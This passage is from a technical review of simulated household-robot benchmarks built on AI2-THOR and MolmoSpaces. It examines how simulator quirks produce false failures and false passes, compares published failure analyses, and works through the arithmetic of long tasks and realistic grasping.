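| Place the mug in the coffee machine | Fit the mug upright under the spout | The handle catches, or the mug stands off-centre |
| ToggleOn the coffee machine | Check that the machine has water and coffee in it, then press the button | The machine slides backwards, or hot coffee overflows |

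The third row is easy for the simulated agent because the documented conditions for opening, closing and switching things concern distance and view and don't require a free hand. A one-armed robot has to plan around the mug it is holding, and might sensibly leave the fridge open until the mug is on the counter. The last row also leaves out some work. TEACh's coffee machine never runs out of coffee or water, whereas *make_coffee-0*, a similar task in the BEHAVIOR benchmark, requires coffee beans and a jar for them.

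Under the documented rules, an agent could also brew coffee into the dirty mug and then put the full mug under the tap. The running water would clean the mug but leave the coffee unchanged, because a tap fills only empty mugs.

Ten commands are a small part of the task even in simulation. Human Followers took about 55 actions on average to make coffee, mostly moving, looking around and searching. Padmakumar and colleagues spent about 150 hours writing the rules for a scripted Commander and Follower, and the pair made coffee successfully in 54.55 per cent of sessions, its best result on any of the 12 tasks. The task therefore still tests whether an agent can find things and knows what to do in which order, even though the physical work is missing.

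Physical robots can make coffee, but they need different skills from simulated ones. According to Electronics360's *Discrete and Process Automation* page, a Kinova arm with seven joints searched a kitchen for a mug, opening unfamiliar types of drawers. It then mixed ground coffee from a jar with water from a kettle in a fixed ratio. The system, ELLMER, uses cameras to follow objects and force sensors to control contact. *AI-Powered Caffeine Machine*, an article on the same robot, gives pouring into a moving cup as an example of why it needs these sensors.

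### Breakage, and what the values leave out

AI2-THOR models breakage on impact. A glass or mug shatters if it hits something hard enough, and the threshold depends on how fragile the object is. Some mugs and bowls are unbreakable. An agent that pushes over a table may also break whatever stood on it. The agent can't pick up the pieces of a shattered glass, so no task can require it to clear them away. Researchers can switch off automatic breaking for a whole type of object.

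Eggs are an example of how coarse the model is. An egg that falls hard enough becomes an EggCracked object, just as it does when an agent cracks it deliberately. The agent can then pick it up and cook it in a microwave, whereas a real egg broken on the floor would have to be thrown away.

The abstracted pick-up involves no grip force, so an agent can't break an object by gripping it too hard. Spills leave no trace, food can't burn, and washing always works completely. Benchmarks that use only these values, including safety benchmarks, can't distinguish a careful agent from a careless one in these respects. They can test whether the agent knows that a microwave must be shut before it will start, though, or that a mug of water must be emptied before it can hold coffee.

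Some of that knowledge is specific to the simulator. *Grounding Language Models with Semantic Digital Twins for Robotic Planning* (2025) gives a language model AI2-THOR's rules as text, including the rule that an empty mug in a running coffee machine fills with coffee. The model can then plan for AI2-THOR's kitchen without working out how a coffee machine behaves. In a real kitchen, it would need to know about filters, water tanks and the particular machine.

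The visible changes also depend on the artists who modelled each object. *PerceptTwin* (2026) describes a system that automatically rebuilds scanned rooms in AI2-THOR. Robots can move objects in these rooms, but a command that changes an object's state, such as slicing a potato, updates only a text description. A planner that reads text can use the updated description, but an agent that relies on its camera still sees a whole potato.

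A physical robot can't look up an object's state in stored values, so someone has to decide which states it should recognise and how. *REFLECT* (2023), a system that explains why a robot failed at a task, was tested in simulation and on a real robot. In simulation, a mug could be filled, empty, broken, dirty or clean, but in the real tests it could only be "filled with coffee" or "empty". Bread, potatoes and eggs had states such as sliced or cooked in simulation and none in the real tests.

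## Sound plans that fail and weak plans that pass because of the simulator

ALFRED and TEACh compare stored values at the end of an episode, and those values change only when AI2-THOR accepts a command. This can lead to two kinds of scoring error. A false failure is a plan that would work in a real kitchen but counts as failed because the simulator rejected a reasonable command or a software fault spoiled the result. A false pass is a plan that counts as a success even though no robot could carry it out or it is plainly careless.

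The two kinds of error may not balance out. False failures lower scores most for agents that attempt actions the simulator handles badly, such as putting things into a crowded sink, while false passes raise scores for agents that rely on the simulator's omissions.

### Reasonable commands that fail

The instructions for TEACh's crowd workers (Padmakumar et al.) include a sample conversation in which the Follower can't put a fork in the sink. The Commander suggests turning off the water, which doesn't help. After learning that the sink also holds a plate and a few cups, the Commander suggests taking something out. The fork would fit beside the plate in a real sink, but the placement fails in AI2-THOR, and TEACh's Followers have no command for nudging the cups aside.

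A less clear case comes from one of TEACh's Boil Potato sessions, where the pot is too big for the sink. A person would tilt the pot under the tap or rest it on the edge of the sink, but the Place command allows neither. A plan to put the pot in the sink and turn on the tap would work in most kitchens but fails in this one. But some real sinks are too small too, so this situation also tests whether the agent can think of filling the pot with a cup.

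When a simulated door touches something, it swings back to where it was, so an agent that stands too close can fail to open it. A real door would stop against the robot and stay half open, and the robot could back away and pull it the rest of the way. *FILM* (Min, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021) describes an ALFRED agent that moves back and tries again after it fails to open or close something. An agent that doesn't do this can fail the task even with a correct plan.

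Selecting an object by pixel also fails once the error exceeds a fixed margin. TEACh's software searches a patch that allows for an error of about five pixels. If the 900-pixel-wide image covers two metres at the distance of a spoon, each pixel covers about 2 millimetres, and a point seven pixels to the side of the spoon is off by 1.6 centimetres. The command fails, although a gripper that opens to 8 centimetres could still close around the spoon. The problem is worst for small objects, and Min and colleagues note that some pencils in ALFRED cover fewer than 200 pixels even from very close.

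Sound plans can fail because of faults in the simulator or the benchmark software. *LERa* (Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues, 2025) reports placements that failed without explanation and objects that AI2-THOR drew without a mask, so an agent could see them but not select them. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models on EB-ALFRED, a reworked set of ALFRED tasks. The original software sometimes put an object on top of the sink instead of inside it, so a correct command led to a failed task. *EmbodiedBench* corrected this, along with ALFRED instructions that mentioned a potato when the task involved a tomato.

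### Plans that pass too easily

AI2-THOR's PickupObject action doesn't check whether a gripper could close around the object. A gripper that opens to 8 centimetres can't hold a lettuce 16 centimetres across, and it can't get under the rim of a plate that lies flat on a counter. A robot might have to slide the plate to the edge of the counter first. In AI2-THOR the plan works without that step, so the benchmark never tests whether an agent would think of it. Plans with steps in a careless order also pass, such as brewing coffee into a dirty mug and then rinsing the full mug.

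EB-ALFRED also removes the search for objects, because its "find" command works as long as the object is somewhere in the scene. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) completed 56.3 per cent of the tasks with camera images and 58.0 per cent without them. It could plan without seeing because the simulator returned text feedback after each action on whether it had worked and often why not. When Yang and colleagues removed this feedback on a subset of the tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 10 percentage points. In their navigation test, where the agent has to move step by step towards an object, taking away the images cut GPT-4o's success rate from 57.7 to 17.4 per cent. The 58 per cent therefore measures knowledge of household routines, and a robot that couldn't see would do far worse.

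Some passes also come from chance and habit. Padmakumar and colleagues compared their trained agent with one that acted at random on the TEACh test that asks an agent to continue a session. In unfamiliar test rooms, the random agent succeeded in 1.89 per cent of cases and the best version of the trained agent in 5.68 per cent. The random agent's successes were all short segments involving a single object and a large target, such as putting something on a counter. A version of the trained agent that saw the images but not the conversation reached 4.23 per cent, so most of the trained agent's successes did not depend on understanding the request.

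### Where people failed in TEACh

People understand kitchens, so their failures in a simulated one are a rough guide to the simulator's quirks. Padmakumar and colleagues collected 4,365 sessions, of which 3,320 succeeded and about one in four failed. They report a human success rate of 74.17 per cent, without explaining why it differs from the 76.06 per cent these counts give.

Success was much more common on simple tasks such as Make Coffee and Water Plant. It was lowest on Prepare Breakfast, which has the most steps and so the most chances for something to go wrong, and on Boil Potato, where people had to think of using the cup. Padmakumar and colleagues name four common causes of failure across the tasks:

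- trouble placing objects, which they call "an artifact of AI2-THOR"
- objects that started out in places where they were hard to see and therefore hard to handle
- connection problems
- one of the two workers no longer responding

The last two causes are unrelated to the simulated kitchen, and Padmakumar and colleagues don't state how many sessions failed for each cause. The failure rate of one in four is therefore not an estimate of how often AI2-THOR makes a sound plan fail. Padmakumar and colleagues describe human success as a measure of task difficulty that reflects both the need to coordinate and "simulator quirks".

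The TEACh benchmarks contain 3,047 of the 3,320 successful sessions. Padmakumar and colleagues attribute the loss of the other 273 (8 per cent) to replay problems, which they link to non-determinism in the simulator. These are the clearest false failures in TEACh, because the replays used the same commands and starting room as the original sessions but had a different outcome. One possible source of the difference is how the physics engine places objects.

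Because of this filtering, every test session is one that two people completed and that replayed correctly. The human success rate on the test set is therefore 100 per cent by construction, and comparing an agent's score with 76 per cent is a mistake. The filtering shows only that the human solution works in that room. An agent with another, equally sensible solution may still attempt a placement that fails.

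The choice of expected changes can also cause false failures. In the session with the large pot, the first stretch of work an agent had to reproduce included moving the items the Follower had cleared out of the sink. An agent that left them there and filled the pot from a cup would have missed some expected changes. Padmakumar and colleagues later restricted the released test cases to changes that directly advance the task.

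### What 150 hours of hand-written rules achieved

The scripted Commander and Follower that Padmakumar and colleagues wrote for TEACh had advantages that no tested agent had. The Commander looked up which conditions were still unmet and calculated the shortest path to the next object. To move an object, for example, the script walked to it, switched off and opened the appliance if the object was inside one, took the object out and closed the door. Each type of unmet condition, such as dirty, uncooked or in the wrong place, needed its own script.

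| Task | Success of the scripted pair (%) | Actions, scripted pair | Actions, human pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make Coffee | 54.55 | 120 | 72 |
| Clean All X | 52.98 | 182 | 97 |
| Put All X On Y | 52.91 | 127 | 104 |
| Put All X In One Y | 50.98 | 150 | 148 |
| Water Plant | 26.70 | 230 | 68 |
| N Slices Of X In Y | 22.51 | 249 | 146 |
| N Cooked Slices Of X In Y | 1.67 | 424 | 189 |
| Prepare Salad | 1.55 | 351 | 254 |
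| Boil Potato, Plate Of Toast, Sandwich, Breakfast | 0 | none | 130 to 360 |

The overall success rate was 24.4 per cent. Four tasks had a success rate of zero because Padmakumar and colleagues did not manage to develop scripts for all of their steps. Those zeros reflect how much work the scripts took and are not evidence about whether AI2-THOR allows a solution. Across the other eight tasks, weighted by their number of human sessions, the scripted pair's success rate was about 35 per cent.

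Even there, the scripted pair failed nearly half the time at making coffee and succeeded only about once in four attempts at watering a plant, though people found both tasks easy. Padmakumar and colleagues believe that more scripts and better handling of the simulator's "corner cases" would raise the rates. They don't separate the two, so we can't estimate from these figures how many failures AI2-THOR caused.

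The TEACh paper concludes that a planner-based solution is not reasonable for TEACh, although one works for ALFRED. Its experiment supports the narrower conclusion that scripting two agents of this kind takes a great deal of engineering.

### How limits on failed actions turn small faults into failed tasks

In TEACh, an episode ends after 1,000 steps or 30 failed actions. ALFRED has the same step limit but allows only 10 failed actions. Bumping into a table, pointing at the wrong pixels and trying to put a fork into a crowded sink each count as a failed action. EB-ALFRED ends an episode after 30 steps or more than 10 invalid actions, although a single step can be a whole trip across the room.

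The limits stop agents from succeeding by trying everything, and Yang and colleagues add that they save computing time. They also make long tasks more vulnerable to the simulator's faults. Suppose the simulator wrongly rejects each command with probability $p$, and the agent simply tries again. If the task needs $n$ accepted commands, the average number of rejections along the way is

$$\frac{np}{1-p}$$

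If one command in ten fails, an agent can expect five or six rejections in an ALFRED task of average length (50 steps), and it reaches the limit of 10 in about 7 per cent of episodes. In TEACh's Prepare Breakfast (295 actions), it can expect 33 rejections and reaches the limit of 30 in about 70 per cent of episodes. In Make Coffee (55 actions), it almost never reaches the limit. If one command in twenty fails, it reaches the limit in less than 1 per cent of episodes in all three cases.

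So a fault that hardly matters in a short task can make a long one nearly impossible, and the agent then appears unable to plan far ahead. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. In practice, a placement that fails once will often fail again from the same position, and an agent that keeps repeating it can use up its whole allowance at one sink.

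Pchelintsev and colleagues ran a related experiment on modified ALFRED tasks. Their agent followed a correct plan and used a checking program to decide whether each action had worked. In rooms familiar from training, it completed 33.0 per cent of the tasks. With the same plans, its success rate fell to 24.6 per cent when they made the checker give the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, and to 12.5 per cent when they made it wrong 15 per cent of the time.

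### Why published failure analyses disagree

FILM, the agent that Min and colleagues built in 2021, was the best on ALFRED at the time. Given only the one-sentence goal, it had a success rate of 24.46 per cent in unfamiliar test rooms. One part reads the instruction, others build a map by estimating distances and outlining objects in the camera image, another suggests where to search, and fixed rules control movement. Min and colleagues assigned every failed validation episode to a single cause, and the table gives each cause's share of the failures.

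| Cause of failure | Familiar rooms (%) | Unfamiliar rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal object not found | 23.30 | 26.07 |
| Object in a closed container | 18.44 | 16.16 |
| Instruction misread | 18.53 | 24.54 |
| Failed interaction with an object | 6.96 | 8.54 |
| Collisions | 6.96 | 11.00 |
| Other | 25.81 | 13.69 |

Many episodes contained several errors, and Min and colleagues counted only the earliest, in the order of reading the instruction, finding the object and handling it. An episode in which FILM misread the instruction and later bumped into furniture ten times therefore counts as a language error. The 8.54 per cent for failed interactions covers only episodes without an earlier error, so it can't be used to measure how often the simulator rejected a reasonable command. The "other" category also includes episodes that reached ten failed actions of different kinds.

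Planning errors are missing from the table because FILM only had to choose a plan template and fill in the objects. Min and colleagues had looked at seven training episodes and written one template for each of ALFRED's seven task types, all in less than 20 minutes. When FILM had to learn the sequence of subtasks instead, its success rate in unfamiliar validation rooms fell from 20.10 to 18.03 per cent.

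Yang and colleagues got a very different result when they examined 60 of GPT-4o's failed episodes on EB-ALFRED, ten from each of six groups of tasks. They attributed 55 per cent of the errors to planning, 41 per cent to reasoning and only 4 per cent to perception. The margin of error on the 55 per cent is about 13 points either way, which is far too small to explain the difference from FILM.

Much of the error breakdown comes from the "find" command. GPT-4o didn't have to spot a pencil from across the room, so it had few opportunities for perception errors. The breakdown also depends on the labels. Yang and colleagues count invalid actions, meaning attempts at physically impossible interactions, as planning errors. These made up 22 per cent of all errors, and moving them to a separate category would reduce planning errors to 33 per cent, behind reasoning errors. Many invalid actions are real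 planning mistakes, such as trying to pick up an apple with a full hand. But the scheme has no label for simulator faults, such as wrongly rejecting a placement.

The term "planning error" also means different things in different tests. In Yang and colleagues' test with a simulated robot arm, planning errors made up 44 per cent of all errors, mainly because GPT-4o gave the gripper the wrong position or angle. In most robotics work, that would count as an execution error.

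In newer work, the failures again come from perception. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into two phases. In the first, a model that processes images and text explores the room and records facts such as which container holds the apple. In the second, a language model writes a plan, while software blocks every action whose preconditions don't hold and a search procedure compares the possible continuations. These agents succeeded in 90.3 to 97.8 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld, a benchmark derived from ALFRED. With only the blocking or only the search, they succeeded in less than a third. The paper traces the remaining failures to the first phase, in which the agent had recorded the room incorrectly, rather than to the plans.

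This result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' 55 per cent for planning. One agent got the objects' locations with almost no effort but had to plan, while the other had software that prevented invalid plans but had to find the objects itself. FILM got its plans from templates. In each case, failures were concentrated in the part of the task where the agent had the least help, so none of the three analyses shows which part of housework is hardest for AI in general.

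Albinhassan and colleagues' guarantee also holds only if the planner's rules match the simulator's. A match is possible in AI2-THOR because its rules are few and fixed. Their agent may also briefly pick up an object to confirm which container it is in, and put it back. This test takes almost no effort in a simulator with abstracted grasps, but on a robot each grasp can fail.

### How to find out what caused a failure

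One way to find failures that the agent's planning didn't cause is to replay plans known to be correct. When Pchelintsev and colleagues did this, the plans succeeded in only about 75 per cent of episodes in ALFRED, but every time in VirtualHome, another simulated household, and in PyBullet, where an arm stacks blocks.

Pchelintsev and colleagues attribute only about 5 points of the missing quarter to bugs in AI2-THOR, and 15 to 20 points to underspecified plans. The plans came from ALFRED's templates, which may call for a knife without specifying which of several drawers holds it, and the replaying agent sometimes went to an empty one. The result of a replay therefore depends on how the agent fills in whatever the recorded plan leaves open, as well as on the simulator. Replaying the exact low-level commands, as Padmakumar and colleagues did in TEACh, isolates the simulator better.

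Pchelintsev and colleagues built a system that revises a plan when an action fails, and tested it on both ordinary tasks and tasks with unexpected changes, such as a microwave that is already open. It raised the success rate from 50 to 94 per cent in VirtualHome, but only from about 32 to 54 per cent in unfamiliar ALFRED rooms. Part of the gap between the simulators arises because even correct plans for unchanged ALFRED tasks failed a quarter of the time. The camera also contributes, since ALFRED's first-person view often makes it hard to tell an open fridge from an empty shelf, while VirtualHome's camera sits slightly behind the agent.

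Researchers can also replace one part of an agent with perfect information and measure the improvement. Min and colleagues did this with FILM's depth estimates, object segmentation and instruction parsing.

| Perfect information about | Success, familiar rooms (%) | Success, unfamiliar rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.63 | 20.10 |
| Object outlines | 34.02 | 29.35 |
| Distances | 26.59 | 30.73 |
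| Outlines and distances | 43.22 | 55.05 |
| Outlines, distances and instructions | 47.44 | 62.48 |

In unfamiliar rooms, giving FILM perfect outlines added 9 points and giving it perfect distances added 11, but giving it both added 35. In many episodes FILM evidently needed both, so fixing only one did not help. An experiment that replaced only one would have underestimated the importance of vision.

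Comparing these results with the table of causes shows the weakness of assigning one cause to each failure. Misread instructions accounted for 24.54 per cent of the failures in unfamiliar rooms, or about 20 of every 100 episodes. But perfect instructions added only 7 points to the success rate, even when vision was already perfect. Some episodes in the language category must therefore have had other faults too, or a misreading that did no harm once vision was perfect. Even with all three kinds of perfect information, 37.5 per cent of episodes still failed. Some of these failures occurred because FILM was not designed to search closed cupboards, but the experiment doesn't distinguish them from failures caused by wrongly rejected commands.

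To tell failures caused by the simulator from planning errors, researchers need a log of AI2-THOR's error messages. A script can sort the messages into broken preconditions (the hand is already full), spatial problems (no room in the sink, or a door hit something) and unexplained failures. The messages don't settle every case, since a sink may really be full, so someone has to check the images for a sample of the failures.

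A weak plan that passes because of the simulator produces no error message, so researchers have to find it by checking successful episodes against stricter rules, such as whether an arm of a given length could have reached each object. The ManipulaTHOR experiments applied a similar check when they counted only deliveries that disturbed no other objects.

An invented example shows how these methods work together. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 200 episodes. Researchers replay the recorded human solution for each episode, and 16 replays fail. The agent failed in 14 of those 16 episodes. The researchers then read the logs of its other 106 failures and find 12 that ended because the simulator rejected placements despite visible space. They rerun the remaining 94 with perfect object outlines, and the agent succeeds in 40.

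| Finding for agent A's 120 failures | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The recorded solution fails too | 14 |
| Placement rejected despite visible space | 12 |
| Succeeds with perfect object outlines | 40 |
| Still unexplained, including planning errors | 54 |

Planning can account for at most 54 of the 120 failures, or 45 per cent. Counting all but the 40 vision failures as planning failures would give 67 per cent.

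The researchers then check the 80 successes and find 15 that relied on a pick-up no arm could have made, which leaves 65 sound successes. If all 26 episodes in the first two rows would have succeeded in a fault-free simulator, the total would be 91. Agent A's corrected score is therefore between 32.5 and 45.5 per cent.

Agent B also scores 40 per cent, but 35 of its 80 successes relied on impossible pick-ups, and the simulator caused only 4 of its failures. Its corrected score is between 22.5 and 24.5 per cent. The benchmark ranks the two agents as equal, although A is better even under the assumptions least favourable to A.

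## What changes when grasping and contact are simulated in full

In 2026 the Allen Institute for AI released MolmoSpaces, a large collection of virtual rooms for simulators with full physics. It includes rebuilt versions of the 120 original AI2-THOR rooms, which ALFRED and TEACh use. In the rebuilt rooms a robot has to close a gripper on a mug and hold it by friction, so an agent that depends on pick-ups that no robot arm could make will fail.

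### Rebuilding AI2-THOR's rooms

Ai2's *MolmoSpaces, an open ecosystem for embodied AI* (2026) says the institute's earlier simulators relied on simplified physics and "magic grasps". In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) explain how they converted about 1,600 AI2-THOR objects for three physics-based simulators, MuJoCo, ManiSkill and Isaac Sim.

Each object needs a collision shape, a usually simplified outline that the physics engine uses to compute contact. If a mug's collision shape were a solid cylinder, a finger could not go inside the rim or through the handle. Human annotators fitted simple shapes to every AI2-THOR object. Kim and colleagues use these mainly for tables, dressers and other furniture, where contact between two finely detailed surfaces causes problems. For objects that a robot picks up, a program splits each one into many convex pieces that together follow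 its hollows. Very small or thin objects also get simple shapes, to keep the simulation stable.

When grasping is simulated in full, an object's mass determines how hard the gripper has to press, whereas AI2-THOR ignores mass in a pick-up. Kim and colleagues compared each object's mass with a language model's estimate and adjusted the object's density where the two disagreed.

Doors and drawers needed the most new information, because AI2-THOR opens them by command. A gripper can only pull open a simulated fridge door if the door has a hinge, so the team recorded a joint type (hinge or slide), an axis, a position and a range for 22 categories of object. An operator then opened and closed the objects with a simulated Franka FR3, a robot arm with seven joints, and tuned the objects' joints and the weight of their moving parts by hand. To tune the simulated arm, the team recorded a real one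 picking up and pushing cubes of known weight and fitted the simulation to those movements. The furniture's physics, unlike the arm's, rests on a person's judgment or a language model's estimates rather than on measurements.

### Four tests of a room

Kim and colleagues let each room run for about 20 simulated seconds so that everything could settle, and saved the new positions. Then they ran four tests:

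- **Stability.** They kept the simulation running and removed any object that went on jittering.
- **Intersection.** They looked for objects that collided with each other. They removed a loose object that overlapped a fixed one, and the smaller of two loose objects.
- **Lifting.** They applied an upward force to every loose object. If it rose less than 5 centimetres and was inside another object's space, they removed it.
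- **Articulation.** They applied forces to doors and drawers. If one moved through less than 70 per cent of its range, they removed loose objects that were in its way.

The table gives the pass rates in MuJoCo, in per cent.

| Rooms | Stability | Intersection | Lifting | Articulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 original AI2-THOR rooms | 100.0 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 99.1 |
| 12,000 generated houses with AI2-THOR objects | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 97.4 |
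| 110,000 generated houses with added objects from Objaverse, an online library | 98.4 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 93.7 |
| 110,000 homes, offices, museums and other places planned by a language model | 94.9 | 93.7 | 99.6 | 65.2 |

The one poor result is 65.2 per cent for doors and drawers in the last group (63 per cent in the paper's text). Kim and colleagues inspected the failures and attribute them mostly to the layout of the rooms, which favours clear routes from door to door. The results also depend on the engine and the thresholds. In Isaac Sim, 92.5 per cent of the original rooms the team tested were stable, against 100 per cent in MuJoCo. Ai2 gives looser thresholds in its announcement, 2 centimetres for lifting and 60 per cent for joints.

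The usual fix for a problem was to remove an object, so the rebuilt rooms are somewhat tidier than they would otherwise be. For example, a cup wedged against a plate in a crowded sink may be missing. The lifting test also pushes the object upwards directly, so a plate can pass even if no gripper could grasp its rim.

### Grasps that worked only in isolation

Kim and colleagues computed 42 million grasp poses, covering 48,111 objects, for a common gripper with two fingers. Their program picks pairs of points on opposite sides of an object where the fingers could press. By the friction model that gives the grip force for a mug, such a pair can hold only if the line between the two points is close to perpendicular to the surface at both ends. The largest permissible angle is

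$$\alpha = \arctan \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.5 the line can be up to 27 degrees off, and with 0.2, as on a wet mug, only 11. For doors and drawers the program considers only handles and similar parts.

The team selected up to 1,000 varied grasps per object from the candidates and tested them. They moved and twisted the gripper while it held the object, and discarded the grasp if the object slipped. A grasp on a handle had to move the door or drawer through at least 70 per cent of its range in both directions.

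The team then tried the grasps inside the furnished rooms, using a floating gripper with no arm. They checked for collisions 4 centimetres short of the object, at the object and along the path between, and then had the gripper close and lift or pull. Many objects turned out to have few usable grasps. A grasp from below counts as good for an object on its own, but if the object is on a counter, the gripper would have to pass through the counter. The program had also ignored gravity, and many objects slid out of the fingers once the gripper had to carry their weight.

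Kim and colleagues responded by favouring grasps that put the object at the centre of the fingertips, or at their edge for thin things such as forks and pens. Most of the remaining failures came from the surroundings. Some shelves left no room to lift an object, some objects were too large, and the gripper sometimes hit a neighbouring object on the way. Pulling on a handle sometimes lifted the whole piece of furniture instead of opening it. AI2-THOR's PickupObject command skips nearly all of these problems. A real arm has more of them than the floating gripper does, because its elbow can also hit things such as cupboards.

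The benchmark built on these rooms, MolmoSpaces-Bench, has eight tasks in which a robot has to find, pick up or place an object, or open or close something. A placement counts only if the receptacle carries at least half of the object's weight and has moved no more than 10 centimetres. The limit on movement is a modest check against side effects that ALFRED and TEACh lack. However, none of the eight tasks involves washing, cooking or slicing. Scores for picking have a correlation of 0.96 with results on real robots, and *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 for cluttered scenes.

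### Where policies fail once the grasp is real

Most recent policies for such tasks are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot's joints. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the VLA that won a 2025 contest on 50 household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K. Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings, ten per task, and noted the errors in each part of the task. The researchers grouped the errors into ten categories.

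| Category | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Grasp failure | The robot did not manage to grasp or pick up the object |
| Placement failure | It found no place for the object or chose a wrong one |
| Collision | It hit furniture, walls or other objects |
| Order confusion | It did the parts of the task in the wrong order |
| Navigation failure | It stood in the wrong place, or could not find the target or a safe route |
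| Skill failure | It could not perform an action such as opening or flipping |
| Improper handling | It held or carried the object badly |
| Semantic confusion | It mistook one object for another |
| Task confusion | It did part of a different task |
| Abrupt termination | It stopped in the middle |

Grasp failure affected more tasks than any other error. This ranking counts each kind of error once per task, so a task in which the robot missed once in ten attempts counts as much as one in which it always missed. When Rasouli and colleagues counted every occurrence, order confusion moved ahead of collisions and was nearly as frequent as placement failures.

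Most of the grasp failures involved objects with no clear way to grip them. For example, the robot didn't push a book lying flat on a table to the edge, which it had to do before its gripper could get around the book. In AI2-THOR, an agent can pick up a plate without this step. These failures were partly due to planning, and a perfect gripper would not have prevented them. Wrong distance estimates were another common cause.

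The order errors would also have different effects in AI2-THOR. The robot in the BEHAVIOR tasks often picked up an object in each hand and then had no hand free to open a closed cabinet. AI2-THOR's documented rules don't require a free hand for opening, so the same order wouldn't stop the robot from opening the cabinet there.

On 20 moderately difficult tasks, the winning policy met an average of 25.6 per cent of the goal conditions, and the runner-up met 19.2 per cent. BEHAVIOR's scoring program, like ALFRED's, checks only the final state, so it can still give full marks when a robot drops a mixer, even though the simulator computes the fall. Rasouli and colleagues rescored the attempts, giving no credit for objects that the robot had dropped or had left tilted by more than 30 degrees when they should stand upright. The averages fell only to 23.9 and 17.3 per cent, because the robots often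 failed too early to damage anything. For rearranging a kitchen, though, the runner-up's score fell from 20 to 5 per cent.

Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) also counted failures in *Failing Forward*, working mostly with simulated table-top tasks. They sampled failures of a VLA, had an AI model label them from video and corrected the labels by hand. Of 424 cases, 267 (63.0 per cent) were grasp failures. In another 96 the robot attempted nothing, and in 22 it went for the wrong object.

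The paper describes this sample both as 424 failed episodes and as 150 failed episodes divided into 424 attempts. The counts add up to 424, so the 63 per cent is probably a share of attempts, and an episode in which the robot missed the same cube four times may count four times. If only the 150 episodes are independent, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and grasping still accounts for more than half.

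Grasping can be expected to lead such lists because a robot has to pick something up before it can drop or misplace it, so early errors hide later ones. *Imagine then Verify* (2026) offers a useful check because its system finds the target, predicts which part to hold, selects a grasp and then executes it. In an analysis of 300 simulated cluttered scenes, execution was the largest category of failure, even though it came last. Otherwise valid grasps became unstable during execution.

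### The arithmetic of long tasks

A chore consists of many interactions, and a single failure can spoil it. If each interaction succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, a task with $n$ interactions succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n$$

At 95 per cent per interaction, a robot completes ten in a row 60 per cent of the time and thirty in a row 21 per cent of the time. Ten is the number of handling commands in the TEACh example of making coffee with a dirty mug. If the robot can try each interaction a second time, and the second try is independent of the first, the formula becomes

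$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^2\right)^n$$

and the result for thirty interactions rises from 21 to 93 per cent.

| Success per interaction (%) | 10 in a row (%) | 30 in a row (%) | 10 with one retry each (%) | 30 with one retry each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 11 | 0.1 | 66 | 29 |
| 90 | 35 | 4 | 90 | 74 |
| 95 | 60 | 21 | 98 | 93 |
| 99 | 90 | 74 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

Without retries, a robot needs a success rate $p$ of about 99.65 per cent per interaction to complete a thirty-interaction task 90 per cent of the time. Small errors in measuring $p$ also cause large errors in predicting task success. The robot would complete the task 11 per cent of the time if $p$ is 93 per cent, and 40 per cent of the time if $p$ is 97 per cent. Distinguishing 93 from 97 per cent takes several hundred trials, far more than most robot experiments include.

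*SO-101 Bench* (2026) provides results to compare with the formula. A policy had to put either one or four objects into a bin, both in simulation and with a real arm. The prediction in the table is the one-object success rate raised to the fourth power.

| Objects | Where | One object (%) | Four objects, predicted (%) | Four objects, observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | Simulation | 90 | 66 | 39 |
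| Familiar from training | Real robot | 97 | 88 | 65 |
| New, of a familiar kind | Simulation | 82 | 46 | 5 |
| New, of a familiar kind | Real robot | 96 | 83 | 52 |

The four-object results come from only 21 to 23 episodes each, but all of them fall more than 20 points short of the prediction. Handling four objects in one episode is evidently harder than handling one object in each of four episodes. The other objects may be in the way, or the arm may knock one of them out of reach. So $p$ measured on a single object in an empty space is too high for predicting results on a long task.

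Retries also help less than the formula predicts, because the cause of a failure often persists. A second attempt at a book lying flat on a table fails like the first. If half of all failures have a cause that a retry doesn't remove, one retry raises the success rate per interaction from 95 to only 97.4 per cent, and all thirty interactions succeed 45 per cent of the time instead of the 93 per cent the formula gives. A missed grasp can also make the next attempt harder, for example by tipping the mug over. If the 424 attempts in Zheng and colleagues' sample do come from 150 episodes, there were nearly three per episode, and every episode still failed.

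However, retries often work. Kim and colleagues counted how many times a policy closed and reopened its gripper before each successful pick in MolmoSpaces-Bench. π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, did so an average of 4.63 times (median 3), and its successor π0.5 did so an average of 2.65 times (median 1). A strict time limit would turn many of these successes into failures.

Another kind of dependence makes long tasks easier than the formula predicts. A robot's successes cluster if it finds some kitchens easy and others hard. If it succeeds at every interaction in half of the kitchens and at 90 per cent of them in the rest, its average is still 95 per cent, but it completes a task of thirty interactions 52 per cent of the time. Rasouli and colleagues found such clustering in the BEHAVIOR contest, where about half of the results were close to either complete success or complete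 failure. When they reran the winning policy with the published settings, their scores on three tasks differed from the official ones by more than 27 points. They suspect that small random differences in the simulator, for example in lighting, caused the gap.

### MolmoBot: trained only in simulation

If simulated contact is realistic enough, a robot should be able to learn from it alone. Most developers add data from real robots because they expect a policy trained only in simulation to fail in the real world. Ai2's *MolmoBot* (2026) proposes instead that enough variety in simulated rooms, objects and camera positions can close the sim-to-real gap.

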